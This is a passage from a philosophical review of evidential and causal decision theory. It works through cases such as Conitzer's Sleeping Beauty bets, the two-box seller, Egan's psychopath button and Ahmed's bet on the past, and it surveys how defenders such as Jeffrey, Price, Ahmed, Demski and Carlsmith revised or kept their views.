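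*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a similar case that involves no dispute about probabilities. Experimenters wake Beauty on three days, and each time she presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button every day. If she presses Left on the other two days, pressing Right today raises her total from $200 to $300, and if she presses Right on those days, it raises her total from nothing to $100. A causalist therefore always presses Right and gets $100, while an evidentialist always presses Left and gets $200.

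Conitzer also proves that a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest possible average payoff if Beauty's acts don't affect what she later observes and the payoffs from her awakenings add up. Bets usually meet these conditions, and Conitzer used bets to show that EDT doesn't guarantee the highest average.

### Conitzer's bets against evidentialists

In Conitzer's version, experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has forgotten Monday. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

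A bookmaker offers her two kinds of bet. On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she accepts every bet, her gains and losses are:

| Monday's and Tuesday's rooms | Sunday's bet | Monday's bet | Tuesday's bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, then grey | +22 | −24 | none | −2 |
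| White, then black | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black, then white | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black, then grey | +22 | −24 | none | −2 |

On Sunday, everyone accepts, because the bet has an expected gain of 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1. Now suppose Beauty wakes in a white room, which rules out the last row. The other three rows each contain one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. The probability that Tuesday's room is not grey is therefore 2/3.

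A causalist considers only the bet in front of her. Accepting it is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses. An evidentialist sees no relevant difference between white and black rooms, so she takes her choice as evidence of what she does in a black room. If Tuesday's room is not grey, she expects to win both bets, a gain of 18. Accepting is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. She would reason the same way in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2.

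She counts the wrong set of black rooms, because seeing white rules out the row in which black comes before grey, the only row in which accepting in a black room loses money. On Sunday she could see that always accepting the later bets would lose her 3 on average, and she would have paid up to 3 to stop herself. An updateless agent takes Sunday's bet and refuses the others.

Briggs's proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes that Beauty has the same information each time she wakes. An evidentialist could avoid the loss by denying that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we saw someone being kind to a person on her left, we would also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that a brain examination could have shown Beauty that the colour of the room doesn't influence how she decides. She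 accepts even if her two choices are imperfectly correlated, as long as accepting in one room raises her probability of accepting in the other by more than a third.

The bookmaker doesn't exploit any information that Beauty lacks. She would accept the bets even if he slept and forgot along with her and told her the whole scheme in advance.

Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss. Two women who think alike share a bank account, and each wakes only in rooms of her own colour. If both are evidentialists, they accept the same bets and their account is certain to lose 2. Conitzer is less sure that this shows irrationality, since rational people can do badly together, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But unlike the prisoners, the two women want exactly the same thing. He calls the argument "a serious blow" to EDT, though it doesn't seem to apply to cases with lesions or predictors,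 where an act is evidence about the environment rather than about similar choices.

### Oesterheld's concession and his proposed fix

Oesterheld concedes that Conitzer's case limits his result. In step 1 of his argument, he holds fixed what the agent does after other observations. But if her choice in a white room is also evidence about what she does in a black room, she can't hold her black-room choice fixed while she considers her white-room choice, and the result no longer follows. EDT with self-sampling can then recommend departing from the policy that was best from the start.

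He proposed a solution in a 2017 post, *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, though he wrote it for unrelated reasons. Roughly, an agent should identify with everything that is perfectly correlated with her. Applied to Conitzer's bets, this seems to mean that Beauty in the white room also counts the awakenings in black rooms as possibly her own. All four rows of the table then remain possible, so accepting is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, and she refuses.

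But to reach this answer, she has to stop treating the colour of the room as evidence about which row she is in, and that is much of the drawback of updateless choice. The fix also works only if the correlation is perfect. If there were a 1% chance that she would choose differently in a black room, she would no longer identify with the woman who wakes there and would go back to treating white as evidence. Accepting would then be worth about 3.9 more than refusing, and the bookmaker could again be certain of his profit.

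## Why do defenders not simply switch to causal decision theory?

One reason evidentialists don't switch to CDT, even when they know about Conitzer's scheme and the termite letter, is that causalists lose in other cases. A causalist does avoid a sure loss to Conitzer's bookmaker, because she refuses the later bets.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she thought he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way she couldn't predict.

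| The seller predicted | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He will buy Box 1 | empty | $3 |
| He will buy Box 2 | $3 | empty |
| He will buy neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money. Buying therefore has a news value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so under EDT he keeps his dollar.

A causalist uses his present probabilities for the three predictions. Call them p₁, p₂ and p₀, in the order of the table. Then

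P(money in Box 1) = p₂ + p₀

P(money in Box 2) = p₁ + p₀.

Since p₁, p₂ and p₀ add up to 1, these two lines add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one box must therefore have at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he infers from his purchase that the box is probably empty, and he values it at 75 cents. If he knows how he reasons, he can foresee that he will regret the purchase.

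Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. A causalist knows that he will buy one of them and expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He would have lost nothing if he had refused both offers.

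### The psychopath button

Andy Egan published a more violent example in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that killing the psychopaths is worth 20 to Paul if he isn't one, that his own death is worth −100, and that leaving the button alone is worth 0. He is now 5% confident that he is a psychopath, but would be 90% confident if he pressed. Then

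U(press) = 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14

V(press) = 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 100 = −88.

CDT, applied to his present beliefs, favours pressing the button, and EDT favours not pressing it. Egan thinks pressing is irrational, and *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported that view.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed's case has no predictor. Suppose that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything people do, and that Suzie believes this but is still free to choose in whatever sense makes deliberation worthwhile. Billy offers her two bets on the proposition P that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

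| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2. But P is about the past, which she can't influence. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a preprint that works through the case in detail, uses a P about Christmas Day, 10 million BC. CDT therefore evaluates both bets using p, her present probability that P is true. Bet 1 has a causal expected utility of 11p − 1 and Bet 2 has one of 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

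A causalist could accept this, just as she accepts taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But when Newcomb's predictor is fallible, a few people who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000, whereas nobody in Suzie's position can collect the $10.

Other causalists reconsider what would have been true if Suzie had chosen differently. On Lewis's account, the distant past would have been the same, but the actual laws would have been broken slightly just before her choice. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz considers Cian Dorr's view that in a deterministic world the past would have been different instead. A causal theory built on that view recommends the same choice as Ahmed does, but Ahmed objects to relying on a kind of dependence that isn't causal. The theory also needs to explain why the prediction in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on the agent's choice in the same way.

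In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) defends an account on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different if you had chosen differently. But if both stay fixed, P seems to stay fixed too, and Bet 1 is still $9 better.

Similar trouble arises over bets on the laws themselves. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga imagines someone whose evidence favours a deterministic theory, and who must either raise her hand to endorse it or keep her hand down to deny it. Suppose the theory is true and she keeps her hand down. On Lewis's account, the theory would have been false if she had raised her hand. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes this kind of problem to the standard account of such conditionals, not to CDT. Elga uses two cases to argue that no theory in a wide class can give all the answers he wants. Fusco (2023)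 replies in defence of CDT, partly by comparing laws with predictors.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Schwarz denies that a rational causalist in Paul's position would decide to press the button. As Paul leans towards pressing it, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. Schwarz concludes that Paul should end up undecided about whether to press and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

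Suppose Paul would be 3% confident that he was a psychopath if he didn't press. Since he starts out 5% confident that he is one, he must be about 2% confident that he will press. Pressing and not pressing have equal causal expected utility when his probability of being a psychopath is one in six, which happens when he is about 16% confident that he will press.

This explains why a reflective causalist wouldn't act on the first calculation, but not why pressing would be wrong. At the balance point CDT ranks the two acts equally, so it permits Paul to press, even though he would then be 90% likely to die. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT against Egan, but grants that the act CDT recommends seems absurd.

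Deliberation does not help the buyer. By symmetry, his deliberation settles when he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. Each box then has a 50% chance of containing money and an expected value of $1.50. He still buys one, though he is undecided about which.

### Tossing a coin

An undecided buyer might let a coin choose his box. If the seller can't predict how it will land, the buyer has at least an even chance of finding $3 and gains at least 50 cents on average, so even EDT would recommend this.

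But CDT never requires him to toss the coin, because tossing it is at best as good as buying the better box. A causalist who breaks ties alphabetically follows the theory and remains predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller might empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. He would then pay his dollar for nothing if he tossed it, so he would choose a box without tossing the coin, as before.

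The seller also doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. Suppose she predicts which box a causalist will buy, is right 55% of the time, and puts $2.10 in the other box. He values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the one he buys contains $0.945 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people.

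Causalists could insist that a fully rational agent is unpredictable. But a seller who has the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, so on this view CDT would have no advice for such a program, or for most people.

### Is an expected loss a mistake?

A causalist can also deny that he expects to lose anything on Tuesday. The −$0.25 is a news value, and by his own calculation he gains at least 50 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the meaning of "expected" is part of the dispute, which is one reason they include Monday's offer. The 20 cents he pays on Monday is a certain loss by any measure, and he pays it because, on Monday, he too expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday.

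He might answer that a theory may reasonably value the same choice differently at different times. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit to taking one box, and afterwards it recommends taking both. EDT's advice changes in a similar way once the agent has looked into transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that an event justifies the change in each of those cases, because the predictor makes his prediction or the agent sees the money. Between Monday and Tuesday the buyer learns nothing and loses no influence over the boxes. The only change is that his choice is no longer in the future, and causalists have yet to explain why that should alter what a box is worth.

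They could change the theory so that he follows on Tuesday the policy he would have chosen on Monday. He would then keep his 20 cents, because refusing both offers certainly leaves him better off than paying to cancel. But the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so a policy of buying one of the boxes looks even better to him. He expects to gain from the purchase, although it loses 25 cents on average. The change can also make trivial choices important. If, before Newcomb's predictor examines her, someone has to decide whether to eat a peppermint, she can also choose her policy for the boxes then, when taking one box looks best.

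### Borchert's imprecise probabilities

Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, questions whether the buyer should have exact probabilities for the seller's predictions. He uses Scott Sturgeon's example of a box of coloured balls, some with red spots, in which exactly one of the three blue balls has a spot. The probability that a drawn ball has a spot, given that it is blue, is one-third, but the evidence does not determine the overall probability that it has a spot.

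In Borchert's view, a predictor's record likewise tells an agent how likely the prediction is given each act, but not how likely it is overall. CDT needs the overall probability, so it gives no advice, and therefore no bad advice. Every exact set of probabilities would favour one of the boxes over declining, but Borchert denies that CDT must therefore rule out declining. His counterexample is a choice between a sure $10 and two gambles, one of which will pay $11 and the other nothing. One gamble is certain to be better than the $10, but someone who doesn't know which may sensibly take the $10.

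Causalists can get advice by adding a rule for imprecise probabilities. One such rule, which Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss, is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose the buyer's probability that a given box contains money ranges from 25% to 75%, and the probability of a full box in Newcomb's problem ranges from 1% to 99%.

| Act | Lowest expected payoff | Highest |
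|---|---|---|
| Buy either box | −$0.25 | $1.25 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 |
| Take one of Newcomb's boxes | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | $11,000 | $991,000 |

A causalist who follows the rule declines the seller's offer and still takes both of Newcomb's boxes. This is probably the best of the replies, but Borchert admits that the rule seems to recommend refusing new information in some cases where that looks wrong.

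It also depends on the buyer's evidence remaining vague. Borchert challenges critics to describe a case in which exact probabilities are justified and stable, yet declining is still the only rational choice. A sales record might provide one. Suppose 1,000 causalists have already bought boxes, 500 of each. Box 1 contained money in 125 of the 500 sales where the buyer took it and in 375 of the 500 where he took Box 2, which is half of all sales. A new buyer who considers himself typical should be 50% confident that Box 1 contains money, without first predicting his own choice. CDT then tells him to buy, though his predecessors lost an average of 25 cents. Borchert could deny that the record applies to someone who is still deliberating, but he thinks that a Newcomb predictor's record can justify exact conditional probabilities for such a person.

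Imprecision doesn't help Suzie, because Bet 1 is better by $9 on every probability she might give P.

### An evidential theory that holds some things fixed

*Egan and Agents* seeks a compromise by modifying EDT rather than CDT. The change applies when some feature of the situation matters to the agent and correlates with her acts but doesn't causally depend on them. Ordinary EDT then compares her acts as though that feature might differ between them, even though she knows it doesn't. Under the modified theory, she should give the feature the same "fictive" probability under every act, for that decision only. By default, this is the simple average of her probabilities for the feature conditional on each act.

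In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the average of 99% and 1% is 50%. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, so the agent takes both. For Paul, the average of 90% and 3% is 46.5%, which makes pressing the button worth −35.8, so he doesn't press it. The proposal gives the answer its author wanted in both cases.

It does so by becoming very similar to CDT. Once the feature has the same probability under every act, the formula is the same as Lewis's, except that it uses an average instead of the agent's present probability. *Egan and Agents* concedes that using the present probability would lead Paul to press. The importance of this difference is hard to see from the paper's own figures, because they make Paul 25% confident that he is a psychopath, and at that level he should not press under CDT either.

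The paper argues that the average is better because conditional probabilities reflect what the agent will know after acting. But a simple average depends on how finely she divides her options. Suppose Paul lists six ways of not pressing, such as sitting still or going for a walk, and each leaves him 3% confident that he is a psychopath. The average over all seven acts is about 15.4%, which makes pressing worth about 1.5, so on a simple average he should press. The paper lets a cautious agent give more weight to the 90% but deliberately leaves open how much, so the theory can fit Egan's case without explaining it.

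The proposal also fails in the other two cases. If the probability the buyer gives each prediction doesn't depend on what he does, then whatever those probabilities are, they add up to 1, so at least one box is worth $1.50 and he buys it. And if Suzie gives P the same probability under both bets, she takes Bet 1.

### How much of this counts in favour of EDT?

Ahmed is an evidentialist, but in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) he argued that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument already existed against CDT. In his view, if the well-known Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, neither do Egan's.

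The seller's offer does add something to Newcomb's problem, because the buyer can decline and keep his money, while nobody in Newcomb's problem has to lose any. But people who decline also have reason for regret, because if the seller foresaw their choice, both boxes contained $3 and they passed up a sure profit of $2. Causalists can say that decliners had better opportunities than buyers and didn't take them.

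Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised a similar case, the Frustrater, in which this reply is weaker. An agent may take an envelope containing $40, a red box or a blue box. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 together, so a causalist with exact probabilities assigns at least one box an expected value of $50 or more and never takes the envelope. People who take the envelope always get $40, while people who take a box usually get nothing, even though the three options total $140 for everyone. Borchert finds the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument more convincing here than in Newcomb's problem.

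Even so, rejecting CDT doesn't commit anyone to EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer call EDT "the obvious candidate" for people who give up taking both boxes, but they note that several other theories also recommend declining the seller's offer. One is functional decision theory, which advises against paying when the termite letter arrives. Evidentialists are also open to sure losses, since Conitzer's bets against Sleeping Beauty guarantee them one. In a post on Dutch books against CDT, Abram Demski says that both theories are inconsistent over time but only CDT is open to the kind of exploitation he describes, and he isn't sure how much weight such arguments deserve.

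Egan's case supports EDT least directly. Paul should care about the news that he is a psychopath because what the button would do to him depends on whether he is one. In the smoking lesion, what smoking would do to Susan doesn't depend on whether she has the lesion, yet EDT gives the news that she has it the same kind of weight. Someone can therefore agree with Egan that Paul shouldn't press the button, and with Lewis that Susan should smoke, without accepting either theory.

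## Which defenders have revised or left evidential decision theory, and why?

None of EDT's main defenders became a straightforward causalist. Some revised the theory so that it no longer gave the unwelcome advice. Others kept the theory and argued that the cases where it gives this advice are not real decision problems, or not ones a self-aware agent would face. The rest accepted the advice. Richard Jeffrey tried the first response and later the second.

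### Jeffrey's theory without causes

In *Decision*, an undated draft chapter from his website, Jeffrey looks back at the theory he and Ethan Bolker published in 1965. In this theory, choosing means making a proposition true, and agents have preferences among propositions of every kind. Someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even if she knows she can't affect the weather. The same formula, V, measures both how welcome the sunshine would be and how good each of her options is, so Jeffrey didn't have to separate what she controls from what she doesn't.

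Skyrms says the original aim of evidential decision theory was to handle cases where the state depends on the act, like the student's exam, without using causal concepts. Joyce (2000) says the first edition of *The Logic of Decision* advised agents to choose acts that would give them evidence of good results, and causalists complained that this neglects what acts cause. Joyce is a causalist, but he thinks nobody can formulate causal decision theory adequately without using Jeffrey's theory as an account of rational desire.

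Nozick had discussed Newcomb's problem in his 1963 dissertation, two years before Jeffrey's book. According to *Preface to this edition* (2016), in the reissue of Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, most philosophers already knew Jeffrey's theory when Nozick's 1969 paper showed a conflict between it and the dominance principle.

Jeffrey came to accept that taking both boxes was correct. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* says that challenges from causalists led to the ratifiability test in his second edition, in 1983. The test changed the theory, because the act with the highest news value could fail it.

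Jeffrey later wrote that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases," such as van Fraassen's Prisoner's Dilemma. James Joyce has since argued that Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability were not compelling, but that valid arguments from it presuppose causal decision theory. If Joyce is right, Jeffrey had a better reason to give up ratifiability than the one he gave, because he wanted a theory without causal notions.

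### The urn

In papers from 1988 and 1993, Jeffrey restated ratifiability in terms of how an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates. He still treated Newcomb problems as decisions. *Decision* describes such a model and cites the 1988 paper for it.

Suppose the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast are independent draws from the same urn. Each ticket is marked "one box" or "both boxes," and at first she thinks every mix of tickets is equally likely. Her choice is then evidence about the forecast because it is evidence about the mix. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that nearly all the tickets are of one kind. Her choice then gives her less evidence about the forecast, because she already knows more about the mix.

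Let t measure how far her opinion has moved. The probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and the probability that it is full if she takes both differ by 1/(t + 3), whichever kind of ticket she comes to expect.

| t | Confidence in the act she is heading for | Gap between the probabilities | Lead of one box in news value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3 points | $332,333 |
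| 97 | 99% | 1 point | $9,000 |
| 997 | 99.9% | 0.1 points | $0 |
| 1,997 | 99.95% | 0.05 points | −$500 |

After t = 997 she prefers both boxes. Jeffrey notes that if t counts thousandths of a minute, this takes her about a minute.

But suppose she has been heading for one box. When she starts to prefer taking both, she is 99.9% confident that she will take only one. If her new preference makes her less confident, the gap widens again and one box looks better, which is roughly where Skyrms's agent got stuck. Something other than her preferences has to move her opinion further, and Jeffrey admits that the model leaves the common cause mysterious.

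### Why Jeffrey stopped calling them decisions

In *Decision*, Jeffrey argues that Newcomb problems are not genuine decision problems. He takes the same position in his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), where he compares the problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase in which each step makes sense but the whole is impossible, because it always goes up yet returns to where it started.

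One of his arguments is that these problems specify too much. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of people who take both boxes and 99% of people who take one. Suppose also that 99% of the empty boxes go to people who take both, and 99% of the full boxes go to people who take one. If the agent adopts all four figures as her own probabilities, her odds of taking both boxes are (0.99 × 0.01)/(0.01 × 0.99) = 1, so she has to be exactly 50% confident that she will take both.

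But deciding involves becoming confident of one act. If she becomes 90% confident that she will take both boxes, and the predictor's accuracy stays the same for each choice, the other two figures must change to about 99.9% and 91.7%. This is a good objection to a problem that fixes all four figures, but most versions give only the predictor's accuracy.

Jeffrey's main argument concerns how an agent treats something as a cause. He suggests, following Arntzenius, that the probability of an effect given its cause stays constant as the probability of the cause changes. He calls this "rigidity." The student with an exam was 90% confident of passing if he studied and 20% confident if he didn't. Suppose his confidence that he will study rises from 50% to 80%:

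| | 50% likely to study | 80% likely to study |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of passing | 55% | 76% |
| Probability of passing if he studies | 90% | 90% |
| Probability that he studied if he passes | 81.8% | 94.7% |

The second row stays constant and the third doesn't, so he is treating studying as a cause of passing, not the other way round.

Jeffrey then considers a smoker who believes that a gene both inclines people to smoke and causes lung cancer, a hypothesis the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s. In Jeffrey's figures, she is 30% confident that she has the bad version of the gene. People with the bad version continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For everyone else, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. The news values below use utilities that reproduce his results: 100 for continuing without cancer, 95 for quitting without it, 1 for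 continuing with cancer and 0 for quitting with it.

| What she believes about her gene | Chance of cancer if she continues | Chance if she quits | V(continue) | V(quit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% likely to be bad | 9.3% | 2.5% | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| Certainly bad | 20% | 20% | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Certainly good | 1% | 1% | 99.0 | 94.1 |

As in the tickle defence, continuing to smoke looks better once she knows whether she has the gene. But Jeffrey concludes that, in her own view, the gene causes cancer and smoking is only a symptom of the gene. This is because the chances of smoking and of cancer given the gene are rigid, meaning they stay the same as she learns about her gene, while the chance of cancer given each act changes.

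He adds that on Fisher's hypothesis, she is already committed to either a 90% or a 50% chance of continuing. She can't choose to make quitting nearly certain, so she is finding out what she was already disposed to do rather than really deciding whether to quit.

Jeffrey applies the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1983 that prisoners who think alike should cooperate. He compared them to people working on the same arithmetic problem, who can expect to get the same answer. Jeffrey objects that the probability a prisoner gives to her partner staying silent if she does will change as she makes up her mind. A causalist would conclude that she should confess, but Jeffrey doesn't. In his view, she is ignorant of what is moving her rather than undecided between two acts.

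This allowed Jeffrey to return to his 1965 formula. If Newcomb problems don't count, he says, an act's news value stays constant throughout deliberation and is an adequate guide to choice. He no longer needed ratifiability or a causal formula.

The drawback is that he has no advice for someone standing in front of the two boxes. He concedes that she can surely take one or both, as she chooses, and thinks this makes the case so bizarre. His treatment of the smoker is also awkward. He says she would be foolish to quit, which sounds like advice, but he explains it as a preference about how her gamble turns out.

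He also concedes that if the correlation between choice and prediction were perfect, and stayed perfect throughout deliberation, taking one box would be preferable right up to the moment of decision. He finds this very hard to accept as a real possibility.

### Eells and Price

Ellery Eells defended Jeffrey's original formula in his 1982 book, arguing that metatickles would lead a careful agent to take both boxes.

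*Metatickles and Ratificationism* counts this as a defence of the unrevised theory. Eells kept the decision rule, but he changed the problem by replacing an agent who knows only the predictor's record with one who also knows her own mind. For her, the conflict with CDT disappears. This makes his position closer to Jeffrey's last one than to Jeffrey's 1983 position, except that Eells thought the agent still had a decision to make. His position also depends on how much people know about themselves. According to Huttegger, Eells tried at one point to distinguish between conscious and unconscious beliefs.

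Huw Price changed the meaning of "cause" instead. He published "Against Causal Decision Theory" in 1986, and by 1991 he was using the defence of EDT to explain causation itself. On his account, roughly, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for an agent to bring about B. Whether it would be effective depends on how much more likely her doing A makes B, judged from her own point of view as she deliberates.

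If Susan knows her own motives, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so on Price's account smoking doesn't count as a cause of the lesion. But if the choice in Newcomb's problem is still evidence about the opaque box from the chooser's own point of view, taking one box should count as a way of getting the million. A causalist who accepted Price's account would then take one box too.

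Price later proposed that CDT and EDT are related much as chance and degree of belief are. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads will normally be 50% confident that it will. Similarly, Price thinks that causal and evidential rules are the objective and subjective sides of one practice, and that the conflict between them over Newcomb's problem is only apparent.

A causalist can reply that this removes the disagreement by giving up what she meant by "cause," since the predictor filled the box before anybody chose. But Price still took the evidentialist side in 2011, when he and Ahmed defended the claim that evidentialists are right because they end up richer.

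### What Ahmed accepts and what he denies

Arif Ahmed changed his position less than Jeffrey, Eells or Price. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he treats EDT as the simpler theory because it requires no causal beliefs. He challenges causal decision theorists to show that adding such beliefs leads to better choices.

He accepts that an evidentialist should take one box and that she can foresee a kind of regret about leaving the $1,000 behind. He doesn't think this regret shows that she chose wrongly, and he argues that causalists can also foresee regret in other cases.

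He also describes a soldier who can spend his last thirty florins on a suit of armour or on getting drunk. A predictor has told the soldier that he will be dead by the end of tomorrow, and such predictions are right 99% of the time whether or not the person wears armour. The armour would stop a sword, but buying it wouldn't make him more confident of surviving, so EDT favours getting drunk. Ahmed suggests that CDT, as he formulates it, may yield no recommendation.

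Ahmed denies that EDT tells people to avoid harmless symptoms in realistic cases. Besides the smoking lesion, he discusses someone who wakes up with no working clock and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work tend to be late already, but many of them run because they know they are late. She doesn't know the time, and once she takes account of her own reasons for running, running needn't be evidence that she is late.

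Ahmed can therefore recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem without recommending that Susan abstain from smoking, as long as no lesion could affect people's choices through their reasoning, as Neal's lesion does.

### Christiano and Demski

The AI researcher Paul Christiano also favours EDT in *EDT vs CDT* (2018). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits him with the simple argument that EDT ranks acts by the utility an agent should expect if she performs them. Under CDT, she may choose using expected utilities she would reject once she knew what she was going to do.

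Christiano accepts some of the advice that troubles other evidentialists. In Demski's example, robots that love smoking mostly refrain from it because they don't know their own utility functions. Christiano thinks this is no objection to evidential decision theory, since anyone who lacks a critical fact can make a choice that looks bad, even with a good decision procedure. Carlsmith is less sure, because he thinks people should be able to avoid this kind of mistake even if they don't fully understand themselves.

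Abram Demski spent a couple of years developing the view that EDT and CDT nearly coincide. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he says he did so partly because he knew of no other coherent account of what would happen if an agent did something she won't in fact do. He represented decisions with causal diagrams in which the agent's act depends only on her state of mind, which she knows. Her state of mind then screens off her act from whatever influenced it, much as Eells had hoped.

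In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski thinks that agents who learn from experience, even evidentialists, would learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows no more than they do about what they will do, because their self-knowledge screens off their choice from the prediction. If the predictor knows more, he thinks they would learn to take only one.

Demski thinks a causalist would learn to take one box as well, because no experiment she could run would show that her choice has no effect on the contents. He admits that this assumes a contentious view of how causalists learn. A traditional causalist would say she already knows the predictor acted first, and doesn't need an experiment to learn that she can't affect the past.

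Demski argued for near-agreement between EDT and CDT, not complete agreement. He thinks EDT fails on Troll Bridge, and he attributed its failures in cases like counterfactual mugging to a separate problem, the lack of updateless choice. He later doubted that he could treat the two problems separately. One of his arguments for near-agreement was that a causalist who departs from EDT can be inconsistent over time. But both theories are inconsistent over time in other cases, and he saw no good reason to object to only one type of inconsistency. So he looked for a way to combine both theories with updateless choice. According to a later note on the post, he no longer endorses that direction but stands by most of his specific observations.

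Scott Garrabrant, another participant in the exchange, partly holds that an updateless version of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner. But he thinks it can be catastrophic for a real agent to pretend to be ideal, and that CDT is better at giving the right answers to agents with flawed beliefs. Someone with this view could think EDT is correct and still hesitate to follow it.

### Carlsmith's qualified defence

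Carlsmith, whose 2021 essay included the friend who can see into the opaque box, rejects CDT mainly because of a case with two copies of a computer program. Each copy can send $1 million to the other or take $1,000 for itself. The copies are deterministic and receive identical inputs, so unless something malfunctions, they make the same choice. Each gets $1 million if both send the money and $1,000 if neither does.

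Suppose one copy follows CDT and is 99% confident that the other will take the $1,000. It calculates that sending the money is worth $10,000 and taking the $1,000 is worth $11,000, so it takes the $1,000. Carlsmith thinks this is a clear mistake, because the copy should expect $1 million if it sends the money. The copies' choices have the lasting perfect correlation that Jeffrey found so hard to accept. If such programs are possible, Jeffrey can't dismiss that correlation as impossible, though a causalist can still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

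Carlsmith also imagines practising for Newcomb's problem with play money. The opaque box is full every time the agent takes only that box and empty every time she takes both, however she tries to trick the predictor. He expects that by the time she plays for real money, she will feel that she can decide what the box contains.

He applies the same test to the smoking lesion. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, but someone starts life over a million times and abstains from smoking each time. If the correlation held, she would almost never have the lesion, despite the 50% rate. Her choice would then seem to give her a kind of control over the lesion, and abstaining would look less foolish. But Carlsmith suspects that the correlation wouldn't hold under this much experimenting, and he says the same may be true in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

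The termite letter objection worries him most. He contrasts it with a case in which a more aggressive predictor writes to the homeowner every year, whatever he predicts. If the predictor expects her to pay $1,000, he leaves her house alone, and if he expects her to refuse, he gives her termites before she reads the letter.

In this version, a causalist refuses to pay and gets termites every year, while an evidentialist pays and never gets them. Paying seems more reasonable to Carlsmith here than in the original case, although the predictor has already acted by the time the letter arrives. So he doubts that the only problem with paying in the original case is that it comes too late to affect the termites. It may matter more that being someone who pays causes more letters to arrive.

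He concludes that an attractive version of EDT probably needs something like updateless choice. Before any letter arrived, the homeowner would want to commit to refusing the original predictor and paying the aggressive one. Updateless choice changes the theory, and it conflicts with what William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

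Carlsmith doesn't consider that conflict decisive. He is more troubled by how far back the agent should go, since she might want to make different commitments just before the letter, in childhood, or before she knew anything about herself.

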